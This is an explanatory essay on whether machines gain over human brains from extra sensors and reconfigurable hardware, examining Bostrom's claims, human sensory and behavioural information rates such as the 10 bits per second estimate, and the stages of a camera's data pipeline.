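# Sensing bandwidth and hardware flexibility: machine intelligence compared with biological brains

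## The two claimed advantages and the arguments for them

Comparisons of machine intelligence with biological brains usually focus on speed, size and memory, but two other differences also come up. Engineers can connect a machine to far more sensors than any animal has, and they can build some machines whose physical circuits change to suit the task, while a brain keeps most of the wiring it grew in early life. The best-known statement of both points is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have over human ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the list on its web page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

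Bostrom gives each point one sentence in the last of his five hardware items, "Reliability, lifespan, sensors, etc.", after remarking on how unreliable neurons are and how soon brains tire. He writes that data flow into a machine "could be increased by adding millions of sensors". He adds that, depending on the technology used, a machine might have reconfigurable hardware that its operators could optimise afresh as the tasks change, whereas much of the brain's architecture is "fixed from birth or only slowly changeable". He grants that the fine detail of the connections between brain cells can change within days.

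Bostrom gives less support for these two claims than for the others on his list. On speed, he compares neurons, which peak at about 200 signals a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. On internal communication, he compares 120 metres per second in nerve fibres with the speed of light, and calculates how large a system could grow if any two of its parts had to exchange signals within ten milliseconds. He gets about 0.11 cubic metres for a brain and the size of a dwarf planet for electronics. For the sensor claim he gives no data rate for either side, and for the hardware claim he gives no figure for how fast a machine could reconfigure itself. The only quantities in the two sentences are "millions" and "days". He also doesn't explain what the extra data would do for the machine. These gaps don't count against the claims, which he offers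 as possibilities, but anyone who wants to test them has to supply most of the argument.

### Brains, chips and bits

A brain computes with neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send out their own. The signal is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where an arriving spike makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, an early and influential essay on how to build a thinking machine, Yudkowsky (2002) says the human brain has a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses. He also says that the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning, has 52 anatomically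 distinct areas in each hemisphere.

A chip is a small slab of silicon carrying transistors, electrical switches that can open and close billions of times a second. On an ordinary chip, the factory lays down the wires between the transistors permanently. Only the program and the data in memory change from task to task.

An artificial neural network is a program of this sort, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit in it takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

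y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number. Training the network means giving it examples, measuring how far its output is from the wanted output, and nudging all the weights a little to shrink the error, many millions of times over. Running the trained model means feeding it new input while the weights stay as they are. Because the weights are only numbers in memory, the same chip can run a translation model one moment and an image model the next without a single wire moving, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, counts this separation of learned knowledge from the device among the main strengths of digital hardware.

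The information a sensor or nerve delivers is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, explain this with the game of twenty questions. Each well-chosen question halves the number of possible items, so twenty answers can identify one item out of 2²⁰, or about a million.

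When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is Shannon's entropy, after the mathematician Claude Shannon. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a fair six-sided die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, per throw. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits per toss because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has none.

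A sensor whose readings can be fully predicted from those of other sensors adds no information, just as flipping a two-headed coin gives none. Two cameras mounted side by side record nearly the same scene, so the second adds far fewer bits than the first, even though its file is the same size. Engineers call the predictable part of a signal its redundancy. A million sensors may provide anywhere from hardly more information than one to a million times as much, depending on how far their readings can be predicted from each other.

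### Earlier and later lists

Writers on digital minds were discussing new senses for machines well before 2014, though they did not mean extra sensors. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), an email to a discussion list, described a sense for computer code. A human programmer reads code line by line and reasons about what it ought to do. An AI with a "codic" sense would perceive the whole program at once, within the limits of its working memory, much as the visual cortex picks out edges, then shapes, then objects. A missing safety check would stand out as an edge does to the eye. One way to build such a sense, Yudkowsky suggested, would be to simulate every line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give a blurred statistical picture of what the line does. He added that such a sense is helpless without a larger system to form concepts from what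 it picks out.

The codic sense appears again in his 2002 essay, under the heading of new sensory modalities, and in Sotala's (2012) survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Sotala classes a new sense as a special case of a new mental module, a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. People see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light because vision extracts what stays constant. Similarly, a mind with a codic sense would recognise two differently written programs for the Fibonacci numbers as the same piece of code. Sotala calls the extension to other fields speculative.

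A sense for code would take in the same information that a programmer already sees on the screen, so any gain would come from better processing. Bostrom lists sensors under hardware and "New modules, modalities, and algorithms" separately under software. The proposal by Yudkowsky and Sotala therefore lends little support to the claim about millions of sensors. Language models have since learned to write software from code presented as plain text, without a purpose-built module, although training may have produced internal features similar to those Yudkowsky wanted.

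Earlier work discusses changeable hardware less consistently. Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* mentions "evolvable hardware", circuits that an automatic search process rearranges, but only as a way to let much larger chips tolerate faults. Yudkowsky's 2002 list includes the ability to add and absorb new hardware, which concerns the amount of hardware rather than its arrangement. He estimated that some five million years of evolution gave humans a sixfold increase in prefrontal capacity relative to other primates, and that computing power would grow as much in 3.9 years if it doubled every 18 months. He came closer to Bostrom's point when he wrote that human brains have very poor support for diverting processing power from one subsystem to another in real time.

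Sotala's survey lists faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory as the hardware advantages. When he posted a draft online as *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, a commenter urged him to add two kinds of chip that greatly speed up particular algorithms and that humans can use only indirectly, as tools. An engineer sets the logic and wiring of the first, the FPGA (field-programmable gate array), by loading a configuration file. A manufacturer builds the second, the ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), for a single job. The published paper includes neither. Grouping the chips together makes it easy to confuse two separate advantages, being closely fitted to a task and being reconfigurable. An ASIC fits its task closely but can never change, so only the FPGA is reconfigurable in Bostrom's sense.

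Later retellings of Bostrom's list mostly leave out both points. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, reduces the catch-all item to machines being "more reliable, long-lasting, flexible, and well suited to their environment", and doesn't mention sensors. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases its case on speed, freedom from sleep and food, copying, trading experiences and better thinking. It mentions neither sensors nor rewirable circuits. Evidently, writers who believe strongly in machine advantages have been able to argue for them without these two.

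### The argument from sensing

Spelled out, the claim about sensors needs three premises:

1. Machines can take in more information from their surroundings than brains can.
2. They can make use of the additional information.
3. The additional information makes them more capable.

A count of sensors does not establish that machines take in more information than humans, whose bodies already have millions of sensors. Discover's *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out* gives a count of about six million receptors in a single eye. If machines have an advantage, it is that their builders can keep adding sensors, including kinds that no body grows. Whether this yields more information per second depends on redundancy and on where the rate is measured, since the rates at the sensor and at the point of decision can differ greatly.

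Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, when he discusses brain implants, Bostrom argues that sending more data into a brain would do little for thinking or learning unless the neural machinery that interprets the data grew to match. The same objection applies to the sensing argument for machines. A thousand cameras would increase a machine's input, but they wouldn't help it think or learn if no program read the recordings. A machine's builders can add processors to interpret the data, which nobody can do for a brain, but then the sensing argument depends on a different advantage, Yudkowsky's point about absorbing new hardware.

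Bostrom leaves out the step from more input to more ability. Sotala uses a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a sensor reading helps only if it bears on some goal. In the die example, a sensor that reports whether the hidden die shows an even number delivers one bit and reduces the uncertainty from about 2.58 bits to about 1.58. Someone betting on odd or even then knows which bet will win. For someone betting on a six, a report of "even" raises the chance of winning from one in six to one in three. The report doesn't help someone betting on tomorrow's weather.

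The sensing advantage also depends on whether the machine is compared with an unaided person or one with instruments. A machine with a detector can register radiation that an unaided person would miss, but so can a person with a Geiger counter. People have used instruments to extend their senses for centuries, though they have to take in every reading through eyes and ears that evolved for other purposes. The sensing argument is therefore strongest where the readings are too many or too fast for anyone to follow on a display.

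### The argument from hardware

The claim about reconfigurable hardware also has three premises:

1. Brains cannot rearrange their wiring quickly.
2. Machines can.
3. Rearranging it gives them abilities, or an efficiency, that software on fixed circuits would not.

How slowly a brain rewires itself depends on what counts as wiring. Bostrom distinguishes the brain's architecture, roughly which regions exist and how they connect, from its synapses, which he accepts can change in days. Much flexible behaviour requires no change to either. Someone reading a book can look up and catch a ball within a second without any connections changing, because different circuits become active. Slow rewiring is a handicap only for tasks that the existing circuits cannot handle well in any pattern of activity.

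The qualifier "depending on the technology used" matters a great deal for machines. An FPGA has the claimed flexibility, but an ordinary processor does not. Adding processors to a data centre does not count either, unless the connections between them also change.

Most of the dispute is about the last premise. Software already lets a fixed chip take on new tasks, and Sotala argues that a mind able to design its own specialised modules might eventually beat biological minds in any domain, even without a hardware advantage. Yudkowsky notes that a computer can use its serial speed to imitate parallel circuits one step at a time. But this takes time and energy, which rewiring the hardware might save. In 2002, for example, he thought human neurons had built-in support for recognising patterns that could take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. Hardware suited to its task can also be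 too rigid. Yudkowsky and Soares's website describes a hypothetical simplified brain that would run at the speed of transistors but could not learn, because the rules for which neuron fires next are hard-wired into its circuitry. Reconfigurable hardware might offer some of that speed while keeping the ability to change.

How much speed depends partly on a rule that Sotala quotes for parallel computers, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can run on n processors at once, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

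1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

The same arithmetic applies to a tailored circuit that runs a fraction f of the job n times faster. If the circuit handles 80% of the work at twenty times the speed, the whole job runs about 4.2 times faster, and even an infinitely fast circuit would make it only five times faster. Rewiring time reduces this gain. If loading the new configuration takes a fifth as long as the original job, the speedup falls from 4.2 to about 2.3. The delay is negligible for a machine that rewires itself once and then works for a month, but rewiring for every small task could make the machine slower than the fixed chip it replaced.

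## How much information the human senses deliver and how much is used

Estimates of how much information a person takes in range from about ten bits per second to more than a billion. They differ because researchers measure at different points between the eye and the hand, and because they use "bandwidth" for four different quantities. The argument from sensing involves comparing a human figure with a machine's, and the right human figure depends on which of the four quantities is at issue.

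### Four meanings of bandwidth

The raw bit rate is the number of bits per second that a sensor or file format uses, including redundancy. A camera that records 30 frames a second, each of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, produces about 1.5 billion bits per second. A high-quality YouTube stream uses about 8 million, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Compression accounts for the difference by leaving out whatever the player can predict from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, along with fine detail that few viewers would notice.

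The channel capacity of a nerve or cable is the most information per second it could carry with the best possible input. Its information rate is how much information it actually carries per second about the input it receives, excluding noise. Zheng and Meister illustrate the difference with a typist copying a manuscript that repeats one letter endlessly. Her capacity is unchanged, but she conveys almost no information because anyone could predict the next keystroke.

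Behavioural throughput is the information per second in a person's correct choices of action. To calculate it, Zheng and Meister subtract one entropy from another:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once an observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist makes no mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts toward her throughput. If she hits keys at random, the two terms are equal and her throughput is zero, however fast she types. Which differences between actions matter also depends on the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, points out that pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

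### From the cones to the optic nerve

Light entering the eye falls on the photoreceptors, about 100 million rods and 6 million cones. Zheng and Meister count only the cones, since these account for almost all of everyday vision. A cone signals with a smoothly varying voltage instead of spikes. The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts, and it wavers by about 1 millivolt when the same light falls on the cell again, so the cell can signal roughly 100 distinct levels. It can follow changes at frequencies up to about 20 hertz. The Shannon–Hartley theorem turns these numbers into a capacity:

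C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies in hertz (engineers call this bandwidth too) and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power goes with the square of voltage, so S/N is about 100², or 10,000, and

C ≈ 20 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 20 × 13.3 ≈ 270 bits/s

Six million such cones give one eye a capacity of 1.6 Gbit/s. The camera's similar figure of 1.5 Gbit/s is a raw bit rate, which is a different quantity. Filling the eye's capacity would require a different, rapidly flickering light on every cone. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light, and most of it hardly changes from one moment to the next, so the information rate is lower. A second eye doubles the capacity, but both eyes view much the same scene.

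Circuits inside the retina process the cones' signals and pass the results to the retinal ganglion cells, whose output fibres make up the optic nerve. There are about a million fibres, and they carry spikes. Zheng and Meister reckon that strong stimuli can drive the cells at an average of 50 spikes per second and that a spike carries about 2 bits, which gives

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 Mbit/s

They offer this as an upper limit.

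A single spike can carry more than one bit because its timing carries information. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives the capacity as about log₂(e/rΔτ) bits per spike, where e ≈ 2.72, r is the number of spikes per second, and Δτ is the precision with which the receiving cell can time them. At four spikes per second and a precision of four milliseconds, the capacity is about 7.4 bits per spike. If the receiving cell could only count spikes over a long window of length T, the capacity would be log₂(erT)/(rT), or about half a bit per spike for a window that holds ten spikes. Zheng and Meister's calculation uses 2 bits per spike, based on measurements that range from 1 to 4 bits for many kinds of neuron.

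### What the optic nerve carries in ordinary seeing

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information ganglion cells send while natural scenes move across the retina. They projected films onto guinea pig retinas and recorded the cells' responses, mostly with an electrode array that picked up many cells at once. The films imitated four kinds of motion: the eye's quick jumps, the flow of a scene past a moving animal, moving objects, and the slight jitter of an eye holding its gaze. The team repeated each film, which lasted 20 to 27 seconds, 60 to 100 times.

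They then divided each cell's output into five-millisecond steps, marked whether a spike occurred in each, and treated runs of up to eight steps as words. The variety of words over the whole film gave the total entropy. Differences between repeats at the same moment of the film could only be noise, so the variety of words there gave the noise entropy. Subtracting the noise entropy from the total gave the information rate, which averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second depending on the type of cell. The rate did not differ significantly between films. Noise took up about 65% of the cells' capacity and predictable patterns in the spikes another 9%, which left about a quarter for information.

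Koch and colleagues estimated the whole nerve's rate by multiplying each cell type's rate by the number of cells of that type, then adding the results. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres. About 6,000 belong to "brisk-transient" cells, which fire in short, fast bursts and send 13 bits per second each, or 78,000 in all. The team estimated the numbers of the other types they had studied from the area each cell covers and its overlap with its neighbours. They assigned 9 bits per second to each of the remaining 30% of fibres, which belong to types they had not studied. The total was about 875,000 bits per second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, so it would carry nearly 9 Mbit/s, or roughly 10, which they compared to an Ethernet connection.

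The sum treats each cell as a separate channel. Cells that respond to overlapping patches of the scene send some of the same information, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, so the true total is probably lower. The human estimate scales the guinea pig figure by the number of fibres alone, which assumes that human cells send as much information as guinea pig cells.

Removing the retina from the animal seems to matter less. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* compares recording conditions and reports a median of 7.5 bits per second for cells in awake mice and 6.2 for cells in isolated retinas. But the cells in awake mice fired far more often, averaging 34 spikes per second, and each spike carried only 0.3 bits. These results give reason to doubt the 100 Mbit/s ceiling, which assumes both a high firing rate and a generous number of bits per spike. Koch and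 colleagues also found that the information per spike falls as cells fire faster, from about 3.5 bits at the lowest rates to about 1 at the highest. At 1 bit per spike, the ceiling drops to 50 Mbit/s.

The rate also depends on what the eye is looking at and on the light. A review of retinal implants, *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, cites rabbit cells that sent only 1.8 to 3 bits per second in response to flashed spots, and guinea pig recordings in which the brisk cells averaged 21 bits per second. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018) found in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* that ganglion cells fire more and convey more information as the surroundings get brighter. A rate of 2 to 20 bits per second per fibre would put the human optic nerve between 2 and 20 Mbit/s.

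Some accounts give a lower figure. *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015), a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, reports that about 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and 10⁴ arrive in the layer of the primary visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. One of the works it cites, *Directed Visual Attention and the Dynamic Control of Information Flow* (Anderson, Van Essen and Olshausen, 2004), assumed a rate of 3 bits per second for each neuron. A million fibres at that rate carry 3 Mbit/s, which is 10⁶ bits per second to the nearest power of ten. The difference from Koch's 10 Mbit/s therefore comes from rounding and from assuming 3 bits per second per cell instead of using the measured 6 to 13.

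Raichle's figure of 10⁴ is harder to accept. Anderson and colleagues place the sharp narrowing after the primary visual cortex, where attention selects a small part of the incoming information. In their model, about 300,000 sample points at the primary visual cortex feed about 1,000 in the area that recognises objects. Zheng and Meister also say that signals from the retina reach the primary visual cortex with little loss. Raichle may have taken an estimate of what passes through attention and assigned it to an earlier stage.

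There are fewer estimates of this kind for hearing and touch, and neither Koch and colleagues nor Zheng and Meister calculate a total for them. Koch and colleagues cite recordings from the frog's auditory nerve, whose fibres sometimes used about 90% of their capacity in response to natural sounds, three times the share they found in the optic nerve. The compact disc provides a rough bound for human hearing. It covers nearly the whole audible range with two channels of 44,100 16-bit samples a second, a raw bit rate of 1.4 Mbit/s. This is about a thousandth of the cones' capacity, so sound would add little to the total.

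### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on only about 10 bits per second of all this. Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. At five characters to a word, she makes ten keystrokes per second. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar would seem to allow log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, per keystroke, but English is so predictable that Claude Shannon put its entropy at about 1 bit per character. Her throughput is therefore

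2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Meister also explained the result to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by counting the strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second. There are on the order of 1,000, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish project averaged 51 words per minute, which is a little over 4 bits per second at the same number of bits per word.

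Since fingers might be the limiting factor, Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates seeing from moving, and found one in competitive blindfolded cubing. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵ (the paper prints 10¹⁶, a slip that does not affect the result), so someone who knows the arrangement exactly has taken in 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds:

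65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

During the remaining 7.3 seconds, spent turning the cube, the information rate was about 9 bits per second. The inspection was not much quicker than the solving, as it should have been if slow hands were the bottleneck.

The cuber has to remember the arrangement for only a few seconds. Zheng and Meister used memory contests to see whether a longer wait changes the rate. In one event, competitors study a shuffled deck of cards and start recalling its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits per second.

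Their full list of activities covers about a tenfold range.

| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Reacting to lamps | which of two to ten lamps lit up | about 5 |
| Tetris | placements by top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| StarCraft | a champion's actions at the height of battle | 10 |
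| Aiming movements | moving the forearm between targets | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded cubing | inspection of the cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words per minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a card deck | order of 52 cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second | 28–45 |
| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | objects named after a half-second view | 30–50 |

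Several entries are imprecise. StarCraft is listed at 16.7 bits per second in the appendix, not 10. The Tetris figure seems too low on the paper's own assumptions, since choosing among 36 equally likely placements takes 5.2 bits and top players place three or four pieces per second, for a rate of 16 to 21 bits per second. For the drawings, Zheng and Meister count 20 bits for naming one of a thousand common objects. The correct number is 10, but their average of 40 bits per second still holds because most participants named two objects in the half second. The speech figure is too high because the researchers who made the recordings left some of the redundancy of language in their count. "About 10" is a round number for values that run from about 5 to 50. This imprecision hardly matters in a comparison with millions of bits per second, but it would matter in comparing a person with a machine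 that handled 100 bits per second.

### The ratio of input to use

Zheng and Meister divide the rate at the senses by the rate of behaviour and call the result the sifting number:

1 Gbit/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10⁸

They suggest that this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. But it compares the capacity of the cones, which they rarely reach, with a throughput that people do reach. Using the 10 Mbit/s that Koch and colleagues estimated for the optic nerve in natural scenes lowers the ratio from 10⁸ to 10⁶. That would still mean the brain uses only one bit in a million, which needs explaining.

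The fraction also compares information counted in two different ways. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* notes that Shannon's measure treats all parts of a signal alike, whatever they represent. The figure for the retina therefore includes every flicker of a leaf behind the typist's desk, while the figure for typing includes only the choice of keys. Any system that recognises things must show a high ratio of input to output when counted this way. Zheng and Meister describe AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which sorted pictures of 1.2 million bits each into 1,000 categories. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, it reduced its input by a factor of more than 100,000, as its designers intended. Discarding most of the input is therefore ordinary, but people seem to do only one such task at a time, whereas a bank of these networks could do many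 at once.

### One thing at a time

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to a switch from parallel to serial processing. Each of the retina's million outputs carries signals from a different part of the image. In the primary visual cortex, some 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each process different parts of the scene simultaneously. Deeper regions of the brain appear to handle tasks one at a time. People given two tasks in quick succession delay the second until they have dealt with the first. A guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, though the ear processes many frequencies at once and following several conversations would be useful. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them in parallel would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand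 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. They would then use 10,000 bits per second, and the ratio would fall from 10⁸ to 10⁵.

One explanation for the serial centre is evolutionary. Early nervous systems probably steered animals towards food or away from predators. An animal can follow only one path at a time, so it had no use for a brain that pursued many at once. Human thought may have taken over this navigation machinery. Memory champions, for instance, tend to learn long lists by imagining a walk along a familiar route and leaving an item at each stop. This would explain how the limit arose, but not which part of the brain imposes it.

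A shortage of neurons is an unlikely cause. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many of the results of experiments on simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet used 650,000 units, equivalent to the neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts, fights and finds food with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that handles goals and plans, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains. Neurons are also not too noisy to use singly, since a cortical neuron firing a few times a second can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does.

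Zheng and Meister suggest, in what they call a very speculative proposal, that experiments have made the centre of the brain look simpler than it is. Laboratory animals usually choose between the same two options repeatedly, whereas making a cup of tea takes about 45 subtasks, each with its own flow of information from eyes to hands. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex contains thousands of modules for such subtasks, and much of its machinery switches between them, but nobody has run the experiments that would show this.

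If the limit lies in the centre, a faster connection to the brain would not raise it. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to build such a connection because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second, and could use a telephone instead. The implants they cite are still too slow to test this prediction. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second. Both help people who cannot move or speak, but an able-bodied typist is faster. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that he agrees neural engineering may be unable to get round the limit, and that nobody really knows why.

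### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out what the nervous system does without conscious thought. According to the university's summary, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks including processes such as walking could lead to much higher estimates.

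Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, has put a number on posture. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each only ten positions and updates them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This is a raw bit rate. When someone walks, the left knee's position is a good predictor of the right knee's, and each position depends closely on the one a tenth of a second before, so the information rate must be well below 465. The sum also includes movements that don't affect whether the person stays upright, just as pressing a key harder doesn't affect what is typed.

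Control theory offers a way to estimate the least information that balance requires. For a simple unstable system without noise, according to *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026), a controller must receive information faster than the sum of the rates at which the system's errors grow. A standing person resembles a pole balanced on end. If the body's mass sits at a height l of about one metre above the ankles, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, a small lean grows at the rate

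λ = √(g/l) = √(9.8/1) ≈ 3.1 per second

Dividing by ln 2 converts this into about 4.5 bits per second. A person can fall sideways as well as forwards or backwards, which doubles the minimum for standing still to about 9 bits per second. This crude model ignores muscle noise, nerve delays and the many joints that can buckle, all of which would raise the requirement. Even this minimum is about equal to the typist's entire throughput, and she could type and stand at the same time.

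Sauerbrei is therefore right that 10 bits per second is not the total for everything a body does. It is unclear how much higher the total would be, and the closest measurement comes from an insect. Zheng and Meister analysed published recordings of a tethered fruit fly that twisted in response to a rotating scene, a reflex that steadies its flight, and found that the response carried only 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in a fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same kind of motion. The recordings covered only one direction of turning, and a fly in free flight may well reach a higher rate.

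Zheng and Meister can accommodate the objection. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which makes choices, and balance would belong mostly to the outer brain. In that case, the 10 bits per second describe the rate at which people make deliberate choices, and a fair comparison with a walking robot would have to count balance for both the person and the robot, or for neither.

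Other critics hold that people perceive far more than they can report, since a glance at a street seems to give a whole scene in sharp colour. Zheng and Meister answer that this is an illusion. Resolution and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but people don't notice because they find detail wherever they look. Readers can check this by fixing their gaze on one letter of a page and counting how many letters they can make out on either side. People who close their eyes at a dinner table can describe little of it.

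They also doubt stories of photographic memory. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws whole cities after a helicopter ride, though with errors in individual buildings. Even if he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. However, in a 1970 experiment, a woman appeared to combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots each, seen with different eyes on different days, into a single image with depth. Since she had studied each pattern for two minutes, she would have absorbed close to 100 bits per second. No later reports have supported this result.

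These replies deal with what people retain, so someone who believes in rich perception can answer that people perceive the detail for a moment but it fades before they can describe it. Anderson and colleagues' model allows for this. They suggest that attention takes in a window of about 30 by 30 points at a time, though they regard the evidence for a window of that size as inconclusive. If each of the 900 points carried a single bit and the eyes moved four times a second, the window would pass 3,600 bits per second, minus any redundancy between neighbouring points. If their suggestion is right, hundreds of times more information passes through attention than ever affects what a person does.

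A further objection is that images people never consciously register might still shape the brain, so that much of the optic nerve's traffic goes into learning. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical black and white stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. If it had adapted perfectly, the change would have amounted to

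log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

Weeks of visual experience would thus have taught the kitten's brain two bits of information. Zheng and Meister argue that the brain also gains few bits from learning the other statistics of natural scenes, such as the mix of coarse and fine detail. These statistics are nearly the same in every part of the image, so the brain can learn them once and apply them everywhere.

The two bits measure how much narrower the range became. Describing the new range takes more bits. Giving both ends to the nearest degree, for example, takes about 15. That is still very little, so the reply works for general statistics of this kind, but it does not cover particular knowledge, such as the look of a mother's face or the layout of a house, which an infant picks up long before it can type or solve puzzles. Zheng and Meister assume that such knowledge enters through the same 10 bits per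 second, and their estimate of less than 4 gigabytes for a lifetime's learning depends on this assumption. They grant that unnoticed input could in principle bypass the limit, but say that nobody has proposed a convincing way it could.

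## How much sensor data machines can take in and act on

Extra sensors can make a machine more capable only if it takes in more data than a person does and uses the surplus. As with people, whether it does so depends on where along the path one measures. Data in a machine pass from the sensor through a digitiser, a link, memory and a network to an action, and each stage has its own limit.

### One camera, stage by stage

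An image sensor is a grid of pixels that turn light into electrons. The electrons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. At 10,000 electrons the variation is about 100, which leaves roughly 100 distinguishable levels, as in a human cone. Distinguishing more levels requires more light, from a larger pixel or a longer exposure.

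The digitiser measures each pixel's charge and records it as a number. If it uses 12 bits, a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second has a raw bit rate of

1,920 × 1,080 × 12 × 30 ≈ 750 Mbit/s

That is half the rate of a finished video before compression, because each sensor pixel records one colour and software fills in the other two. The camera measures less than 750 Mbit/s of real information. A hundred levels need only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so about five of the twelve bits in a bright pixel record noise.

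Streaming services send high-definition video at about 5 to 8 Mbit/s, roughly a hundredth of the camera's raw rate of 750 Mbit/s. Only part of this reduction comes from removing redundancy. Lossless compression, which removes only what is predictable, usually shrinks camera footage to between a half and a third of its size. The rest of the saving comes from discarding noise and fine detail. Noise is unpredictable and so hard to compress, but it carries no information about the scene. A few megabits per second is therefore a better guide than the raw rate to how much a viewer learns from the camera.

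A typical camera link in a car carries about 6 Gbit/s, enough for eight of these cameras. Memory bandwidth can be far higher. Nvidia's B200, a chip for running neural networks, moves about 8 terabytes a second to and from its memory, which would be enough for some 85,000 such camera streams if the chip did nothing else. In practice, much of that traffic is the network's own weights. One camera produces 8 terabytes of raw data a day, so storage fills quickly.

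A program then converts the frames into a form the network can use. In many recent models this means tokens, the units in which a model takes in text, images or sound. Each token or pixel requires arithmetic operations, so the chip's speed limits how many tokens or pixels the network can process in a second. Acting on the result also takes time. A car's hydraulic brakes take around a tenth of a second to build up pressure, and the camera delivers three more frames in that time.

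Information theory puts a firm limit on the whole chain. If X is the scene, Y is what one stage passes on and Z is what the next stage makes of it, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information that Y carries about X. No later stage can recover what an earlier one has dropped. An extra sensor in front of a stage that is already full can't increase the amount that gets through, though it can give that stage better material to choose from.

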